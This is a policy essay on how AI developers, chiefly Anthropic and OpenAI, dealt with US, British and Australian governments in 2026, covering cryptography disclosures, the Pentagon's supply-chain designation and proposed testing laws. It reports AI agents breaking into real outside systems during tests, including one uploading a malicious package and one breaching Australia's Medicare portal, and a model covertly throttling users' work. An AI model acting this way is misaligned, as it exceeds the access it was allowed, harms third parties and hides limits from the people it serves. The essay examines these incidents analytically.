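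Without those dates, outsiders cannot check whether "promptly" is accurate. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives some of the timing, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been talking privately with the administration since the summer. The companies told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

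Officials therefore had time to prepare. On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say these algorithms do not share the weaknesses. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA also told those operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, without stating that anyone had broken them.

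Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the agency had learned of the discovery from its US government partner through classified channels. He called the discovery "new" and "valid" but referred questions about the discoverer to the NSA, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Britain therefore depended on Washington's willingness to share the news, even though the country's own AI Security Institute tests both companies' models. Governments with weaker intelligence ties to Washington may have had to wait for the public warning.

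The British and American governments drew slightly different conclusions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the American assessment of the threat, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*. But the NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations should finish the most urgent upgrades by 1 January 2031. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, recommended "a measured approach" for most users. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

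Most of this would have happened after any credible discovery, however the companies reported it. The early private report mainly gave officials time to agree on advice and brief an ally before attackers knew there was anything to look for.

The secrecy also caused confusion. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It had shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government first. Many people could not tell whether the NSA's warning referred to this research, and Whitehouse had to explain that the two were unrelated. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which bitcoin plunged and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. One US official said that people did not have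 to hoard food.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a blog post from the day before the companies' statement, blamed the government for leaving the public to work from "breadcrumbs". NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had issued one short notice that named no algorithms. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

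Naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look, and most people can follow the advice to upgrade without knowing which ones are weak. But without the names, an organisation that cannot replace everything at once has to guess what to replace first.

### Whether officials treated the two companies alike

In public, officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike during this episode, although the Pentagon had designated only Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The White House shared the companies' joint statement on X, alongside one from the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who wrote that cooperation "among these companies and the federal government is essential". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that both companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in late September, covering internal controls, audits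 and board oversight. Both companies also attended a White House meeting about the accord on 3 December.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, adding that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited a prominent cryptographer's view that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". AFP took this as a sign that the companies were still running cryptography tests.

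The government's private treatment of developers is harder to compare. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and the NSA examines such models more closely than the public knows. He did not name the developers, so we cannot tell whether Anthropic has fared worse than its competitors.

The two companies' positions were very different outside this work. The NSA, part of the Pentagon, was relying on Anthropic's warnings while the department's leaders kept the company out of their supply chain. On 20 November, two days after the government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's case, Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

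Michael gave Anthropic's terms of service as the reason, and said they ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. This objection covers more than the two restrictions over which the contract talks had broken down, and is very different from the fear of sabotage in his March memorandum. Even an early warning about encryption does not change a company's terms. Michael had drawn a similar distinction in May, when he told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

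If VandeHei's chronology is right, Anthropic had been warning the NSA for months when Michael gave the November interview, and the warnings had not softened the Pentagon's position. But few people knew about the warnings, and Michael may not have. The joint statement came two weeks after the interview, and it is too early to tell whether it changed anyone's mind. Officials' praise that week is weak evidence of trust, because they were trying to calm the markets and had little reason to criticise the companies helping them.

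### Claude's break-ins during tests

Anthropic's summer disclosures were more awkward because they involved its own models. Between 30 July and 9 September, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository where programmers share code.

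Anthropic judged its models' behaviour to be misaligned, meaning that it was not what the company intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The assessment did not cover a separate incident that British government testers reported, so at least one case became known without relying on the company to disclose it.

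Anthropic could have described these incidents as simple errors in the test set-up, but it went further, which is some evidence of honesty. However, it was judging itself, and the people whose systems Claude entered may have wanted to know other things. Other developers could also use the disclosure to check their own test networks for the same mistake.

It is hard to tell how that candour affected governments, because several developers had similar incidents at about the same time. In July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. The breaches led some technology and government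 leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. On 5 August the NCSC issued a statement about "recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations". Officials seem to have reacted to the industry's incidents as a whole, so their responses give little indication of whether Anthropic's account raised or lowered their opinion of the company.

About a month after the first disclosure, U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic, so the break-ins evidently had not destroyed his confidence. The Pentagon kept its supply-chain risk designation for reasons that predated the incidents.

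After the break-ins, the Pentagon could have made the new argument that a developer whose models break into strangers' systems during a test may not control them well enough for military work. That argument would apply equally to OpenAI, one of the suppliers replacing Anthropic, yet the Pentagon continued the switch after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. OpenAI does not appear to have lost its place over the hack or the slow reaction, whereas Anthropic is being replaced after refusing a contract term.

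By December the administration was asking all the signatories of the White House accord for the same precautions. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would introduce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The wording closely fits the summer's break-ins. The promises are voluntary and the deadlines have not yet passed, so nobody knows how well the companies will keep them or how officials would respond if one did not.

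### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

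If the effects were minor, the damage alone does not explain so strong a reaction. A foreign company's software had entered a government health system without permission, which would probably have caused a political row even if OpenAI had told the government the same day. The delay was a further grievance because for about three months the officials responsible could not examine the breach, close the gap or decide whether to tell patients. It is unclear from the prime minister's words how much of the anger each caused, but the delay probably strengthened the demand for tougher rules.

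It also matters when OpenAI discovered the Australian breach. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The age of these cases suggests that OpenAI may have been going back through its records, and could have discovered the Australian breach long after it happened. In that case, its main failure was in monitoring. If OpenAI knew in June and waited, it failed to be candid, and the Australian government would have much better grounds for doubting its next report.

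OpenAI's experience in Washington in December was very different. The two cases don't show that governments reward early reports and punish late ones, because they differed in more than timing. In December OpenAI was reporting a flaw in mathematics that other people had built on, whereas the Australian case involved harm done by OpenAI's own product. A government has more reason to thank a company for the first kind of report, even if both arrive on time. The Australian government also had to deal with a foreign company over a breach of its own system.

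A better comparison would be a developer that promptly told a government about a break-in by its own model. Anthropic's disclosures in the summer come closest, but they don't include how soon the owners of the affected systems or their governments found out. The Australian case is therefore reasonable evidence that reporting late makes a bad event worse for a developer, but much weaker evidence that reporting promptly would have earned OpenAI any trust.

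## Whether early access earns trust or bargaining power

Anthropic gave government testers its models before, during and after its dispute with the Pentagon, which designated it a supply-chain risk anyway. Trade associations and policy groups expect this to make companies warier of the government. The Pentagon's supporters think testing has little to do with whether a supplier's terms are acceptable. Early access might still give a developer some bargaining power if agencies come to want the model, but several critics suspect that it reduces that power or mainly serves the company's own aims.

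### Whether designation deters candour

Four technology trade associations told the D.C. Circuit in April, in a brief by Wolff and colleagues, that companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Since 1994 Congress has required agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, largely on customary commercial terms, so many software companies sell to the Pentagon on the same terms they offer other customers. The associations were particularly worried that an ordinary disagreement over those terms could now lead to a security finding.

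Matt Schruers, who heads one of the four associations, complained of "substantial business uncertainty" after the court refused to suspend the designation (WTOP, *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, 2026). Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, said officials should be encouraging innovators to work with government, "not scaring them off" (MacKenzie, in *Court Blocks Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Plummer had also joined former defence and intelligence officials in asking Congress to investigate.

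Civil liberties groups worry more about speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which joined briefs supporting Anthropic, called the designation "an obvious act" of retribution in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). Judge Lin had written that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic", in a passage quoted by ABC News. If so, other developers were the intended audience. The D.C. Circuit majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public concerns and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but the designation may still worry executives at other developers, whichever court was right.

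These arguments are about selling to the government and criticising it, and have little bearing on showing it an unreleased model. Developers have continued to give it that access. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements two months after the designation, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in reporting the cryptographic flaws. If the designation discouraged companies from working with testers, the effect is not visible in their formal commitments.

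A company can honour a testing agreement and still volunteer less in conversation, and nobody records the questions that employees decide not to ask. Employees have a reason to stay silent, because the D.C. Circuit majority counted an Anthropic executive's concerns about an overseas mission against the company. The opinion, as quoted by Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, describes "alarm" at the Pentagon and at the prime contractor that provides Claude. An engineer who doubts that a model can do what a commander wants may now keep quiet, which is a more plausible loss than a refusal to sign agreements and a worse one for the military.

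### The argument that access is beside the point

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in Washington. Joel Thayer, a lawyer there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). On this view, being open with testers cannot help a developer, because the military objects to the conditions the developer attaches to its model.

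This fits the evidence fairly well. Emil Michael was still complaining about Anthropic's terms of service in November, after months of private warnings to the NSA. The testing agreement did not settle who would decide what Claude could do in a war.

The argument is a better case for refusing to buy a developer's models than for designating the developer a supply-chain risk. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could drop Claude, and Thayer himself agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". His colleague Leigh Ann O'Neill went further, writing that once a company is intertwined with national-security operations, the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply-chain concerns (O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). Uncertainty is a poor test, because nobody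 can fully predict any large AI model, including those that replaced Claude.

Thayer and O'Neill also rely heavily on the word "lawful". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that surveillance law has large gaps. According to the brief attached to the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), no statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans from commercial brokers, even when they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get it. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" is therefore agreeing to a wide range of uses. This is a strong answer to the claim that existing law protects the public, but it does not show that a private company should fill the gap. Thayer could reply that Congress should.

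The government's lawyers made it harder to treat trust as a separate matter when they argued in California that officials could not trust Anthropic not to poison its models. If distrust is the reason for a designation, a record of candour with government testers is relevant evidence, and the Pentagon should have weighed it. In Washington, the Pentagon won after the majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, a theory that gives a developer's honesty the least weight.

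### How much power demand for a model gives

Hardly anyone in the dispute openly claimed that early access gives developers bargaining power, perhaps because a developer would be unwise to admit it. The idea is clearest in its critics' complaints. O'Neill accused Anthropic of marketing itself as indispensable and objected to tying up military decisions in "private, contractual leverage".

Events in the spring gave the idea some support. On 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, CNBC reported in a headline cited by Wolff and colleagues that President Trump thought the company was "shaping up" and a deal with the Pentagon was possible. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reports that during the export controls, more than 100 American institutions got Mythos back while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. Officials evidently moved faster where important institutions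 wanted the model.

But no deal with the Pentagon followed, and in June the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation. Anthropic also made a concession to bring back Fable 5. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, it added guardrails that block some cybersecurity queries and pass them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Bove (2026) described the result as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A company with strong bargaining power might have got its model back unchanged, although the new limits may also have been sensible security measures.

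OpenAI's experience suggests that demand for a developer's models can bring government control instead of bargaining power. The Pentagon had not designated OpenAI, which was supplying replacements for Claude. Yet Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Mowshowitz called the arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime". Officials who want a model are also likely to consider it dangerous enough to restrict, whatever they think of its developer.

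Scarcity matters more than access here. The military needed seven months to replace Claude, which gave Anthropic some time but not better terms. Anthropic could not easily have threatened to withhold its models from agencies to get better terms, because that would have slowed the repair of software that the public relies on and looked exactly like the veto Michael had accused the company of wanting. The more a developer uses access as leverage, the more it fits the Pentagon's description of a risky supplier.

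### Critics who think access gives too much away

Andreas Kirsch, who is campaigning for union recognition at Google DeepMind, thinks the company relied on a strong safety culture and trust-based leadership when it needed formal governance. As Mowshowitz summarizes his view, DeepMind then signed a Pentagon contract so loosely worded that the Pentagon can do what it wants, although 600 employees had signed a letter urging the company not to give in. His complaint is about selling to the government, but it also applies to voluntary testing, where officials make no enforceable promises either. A developer that relies on their goodwill has little recourse if they change their minds.

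In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026), David Gantt calls company-imposed limits "reverse regulation" and objects to them because private firms set the terms on which public institutions use a technology. He points out that seven AI companies promised the Biden White House in 2023 to test models before release, and that most had quietly retreated by 2025. This gives officials a reason to discount voluntary access, which a company can withdraw. But the testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 have survived a change of president.

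*How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, in The American Conservative, makes the most hostile version of the argument. It argues that Anthropic's safety warnings serve its wish to control the technology. The article notes that the company declined to sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and that it lobbies for compulsory safety testing. Amodei denies wanting a ban on open-weight models as a category.

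Compulsory testing would probably suit Anthropic better than a small rival, since Anthropic already has the staff and is used to testing. But it would have to obey the same rules, and refusing the Pentagon's terms has cost it a great deal of business. A self-interested company could still have judged that refusing was good for its reputation. We cannot determine Anthropic's motives from its lobbying, and what officials believe about those motives matters more when it bargains with them.

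The same article reports that AI researchers found Fable 5 covertly throttling their work, and that Anthropic responded by making the throttling visible. This charge should worry Anthropic more. Fable 5 is a commercial model, and there is no evidence of a similar hidden limit in Claude Gov. But according to the legal-analysis site Lawfare, the government's lawyers had told Lin that they feared "undisclosed guardrails" expressing the company's private morality. Hiding a limit from paying customers gives that fear some basis, even if the developer shows government testers everything. It also weakens Anthropic's best argument in court, which was that it stated its restrictions openly.

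### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let government testers use an unreleased model. Let G be its gain from sharing, such as useful findings and goodwill, C the downsides, such as staff time and the risk of a leak, and L its loss if an agency designated it a supply-chain risk. The chance of designation is p if the developer shares and q if it does not.

Sharing is then worth G − C − pL on average, and keeping the model private is worth −qL. The developer does better by sharing if

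G − C > (p − q)L.

In this invented example, G is $50 million and C is $20 million, so sharing brings a net gain of $30 million before accounting for any change in the risk of designation.

| Effect of sharing on the risk | p | q | (p − q)L if L is $1 billion | (p − q)L if L is $5 billion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it slightly | 8% | 10% | −$20 million | −$100 million | Share |
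| None | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | Share |
| Raises it slightly | 12% | 10% | $20 million | $100 million | Share if L is $1 billion, but not if it is $5 billion |
| Raises it a lot | 20% | 10% | $100 million | $500 million | Do not share |

A fivefold increase in L changes the decision in only one row. If sharing has no effect on the risk, the developer faces the same expected loss either way, so the size of L doesn't matter. If sharing lowers the risk, a larger L makes sharing more attractive. A larger L counts against sharing only if sharing raises the risk (p > q). In that case, the developer can tolerate an increase in risk of up to three percentage points if the loss is $1 billion, but only 0.6 points if it is $5 billion.

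The trade associations' warning applies better to the decision to sell to the Pentagon than to the decision to give testers early access. A developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon has little chance of a contract dispute with it, so its risk of designation is close to zero. Suppose a contract would earn $100 million and carry a 5% chance of designation. If designation would cost the company $5 billion, the expected loss is $250 million and the company should not sell. If it would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $50 million and the company should sell. The threat of designation can therefore drive companies out of defence work without giving them any reason to avoid testers.

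The real values of p and q are hard to estimate. When the Pentagon acted in March, Anthropic and OpenAI had testing agreements with CAISI, while Google and xAI did not yet have them. The Pentagon designated only Anthropic, which was also the only one of the four to refuse "all lawful uses" in public. OpenAI shared its models without suffering for it. This suggests that the contract mattered and testing did not, so p and q were probably about equal. Nobody can check this properly, because no developer has refused the Pentagon's terms without also sharing its models.

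Sharing could lower the risk of designation if it corrected officials' errors, such as Michael's mistake about access to deployed models. But a briefing helps only if it reaches the official who decides, and Michael's memorandum drew on nothing from CAISI.

It could also raise the risk of other penalties. Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, the British institute and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to a company statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find a way around them eventually. The export controls still followed within days. The company's openness does not seem to have caused the controls, but it did not make the government much more patient.

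Officials can also change q by holding a refusal to share against a developer, which makes keeping a model private riskier. In June, administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a voluntary order. When refusing carries this added risk, sharing becomes the better choice even though it earns the developer no trust.

### Refusals that a developer writes down

The D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 could make some kinds of openness riskier, because the majority used Anthropic's own account of its training against the company. According to National Law Review's summary, the test is whether a supplier could "deny, disrupt, or limit" functions the government considers operationally necessary.

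Developers also give testers written descriptions of what their models refuse, because testers need to know what a safeguard is meant to block before they can measure how well it works. Under the ruling, those descriptions could be evidence that the developer can limit what a military user gets. Giving CAISI a version without safeguards shows that the developer decides which version each customer receives.

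Writing less down in response would be a mistake, because a tester or a soldier can find an undocumented refusal by asking the model. The government made so much of hidden guardrails that an unexplained refusal in a military system would look much worse than a documented one. Documents also help a developer argue that the statute's other requirement, that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available, isn't met. If the Pentagon knows exactly what a model will refuse, it can test for those refusals, ask for a version without them or keep the model away from the tasks they affect.

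It would probably be sensible for a developer to document each version separately, stating which refusals it has trained into its government model and which exist only in the commercial one, and to let testers confirm this. Anthropic argued that Claude Gov differs from the commercial Claude, but the majority still inferred that the company was willing to enforce contract terms through training. A signed list of the government model's refusals, checked by an outside body, would have made that inference harder to draw.

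Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the ruling reaches well beyond AI. The firm asks whether a logistics contractor would be a supply-chain risk for refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, and whether a cloud provider would be one for threatening to cut off a customer that had not paid. These examples stretch the ruling, since an agency head would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary. But the question about the cloud provider is fair, because switching off a service denies its function just as a model's refusal does.

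### Keeping testers apart from buyers

One remedy is to separate the officials who test models from those who buy them. A developer could then show testers a weakness without worrying that buyers would use it in contract negotiations. The British AI institute already works roughly this way, as CAISI did before the June order brought in the NSA.

Complete separation would shut out the NSA's expertise and keep test results from the Pentagon, which has good reason to want warnings about models it already uses. It would also block favorable findings. In March Michael told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was still working with counterintelligence and law enforcement to assess whether Anthropic's models might contain "technical exploits", as Wolff and colleagues noted. CAISI could have helped with that assessment, but strict separation would have prevented it from doing so.

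A better rule would let testers pass results to buyers only with the developer's consent or if they find evidence of deliberate tampering. In the model, this would keep p close to q, so developers would have no reason to avoid testers. The rule would not have prevented Anthropic's designation, which did not involve test results.

### Legal protection for shared information

Congress has already tried to encourage companies to share unwelcome information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of software vulnerabilities. A company that shares them through the Department of Homeland Security's channel is protected from lawsuits, and its report is exempt from public-records requests. Agencies may use the information only for listed purposes, chiefly cybersecurity. With a narrow exception, they may not use it to regulate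 the company's lawful activities.

The act is an unreliable foundation. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November and then extended it for short periods, the latest ending on 30 September 2026. Information that companies shared while the act was in force stays protected, but reports made after that date will be protected only if Congress extends it again.

The act also fits AI testing badly. It would probably cover a flaw that Mythos found in a web browser, but probably not a report that a model refuses certain orders or can help build a weapon, because such reports don't describe a threat to a computer system. It would be a weak defence against a supply-chain risk designation. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that declining to buy a product does not regulate anyone, and that keeping a risky supplier out of a network is itself a cybersecurity purpose.

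A similar law for AI would therefore have to mention exclusion directly. It could forbid an agency to base a designation on anything a developer disclosed in voluntary testing, except malicious code or deliberate deception, because no government should promise to ignore a backdoor. Enforcement would be harder. A developer cannot see the classified evidence in a section 4713 case, so judges would have to check whether the developer's disclosures had counted against it.

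### Limits on designating American companies

Congress could also narrow the exclusion laws. Limiting them to foreign companies would be simple but too blunt. A spy could compromise an American supplier, and Lin herself did not hold that an adversary must be foreign. Thayer is right that a supplier can create an operational risk without intending sabotage.

A more precise rule would exempt restrictions that the supplier has openly stated in its contract, which is close to Judge Henderson's reading of section 4713. The Pentagon could still refuse such terms, buy from someone else and use ordinary contract clauses to bar its contractors from using the product in Pentagon systems. But it would have to show that something was hidden before calling the supplier a security risk. As Judge Katsas pointed out, a company might enforce an open term through training that no user can see. The exemption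 should therefore cover only limits that the developer has described to the Pentagon and let it test.

A Lawfare article published after Hegseth's February announcement took a similar middle position, accepting that Claude raised "vendor reliability issues" for the government but concluding that the designation went beyond what the law allowed. The D.C. Circuit has since disagreed about section 4713. The policy argument still stands, because Congress can change the statute even if the judges read it correctly.

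Such a change would do little for testing directly, because it would lower p and q together. It would mainly help sales, by making a dispute over terms less likely to end in a designation. That would address the trade associations' original concern about sales.

### Compulsory testing and reporting

Congress could instead take the decision away from developers. Three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

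| Proposal | Sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies; makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; most measures take 18 months to start |

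The model gives a reason to make early access compulsory. G counts only the developer's gain, but hospitals and power companies also benefit when testers find a danger early. Developers will therefore share too little if sharing is voluntary, even if p and q are equal. A compulsory rule also protects a cooperative company from rivals that skip the tests to launch sooner.

If the law required testing, sharing models would no longer show goodwill, because a developer gets little credit for obeying the law. Developers would get rules in exchange. If officials had to follow published criteria, they would find it harder to treat a company they disliked differently from its competitors. Anthropic has asked for a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases, and the MONITOR Act comes closest of the three to providing one because it would put the decision before release.

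Housing the regulator in the Commerce Department is a drawback. The department includes CAISI and also imposed the June export controls, so it would test models, license them and punish their makers. Developers might then tell it only what the law requires. Separate offices for these jobs, with limits on what information they share, would help.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it wants, and that he would reject Anthropic's terms even as a compromise. The American Conservative accuses Anthropic of wanting too much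 regulation, whereas Mowshowitz objects that it asked for a bad version of regulation. Requiring a court order would at least give a developer a hearing before it lost a product, and Anthropic got no such hearing in June.

Reporting rules are a more modest step. Representative Nate Moran has introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which applies to models above a capability threshold, according to Mowshowitz's June post. A Senate bill would cover incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, The Vanguard USA reports. With a fixed deadline, a developer would not have to guess how officials will react to bad news, and officials could judge it on whether it reported in time. But an American law might not require a company to tell a foreign government, so it might not have alerted Australia to the Medicare breach any sooner.

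Neither compulsory testing nor compulsory reporting would by itself limit the power the Pentagon used in March. A developer could submit every model to a new regulator and report every incident on time, and the defense secretary could still designate it under section 4713 for refusing a contract term.
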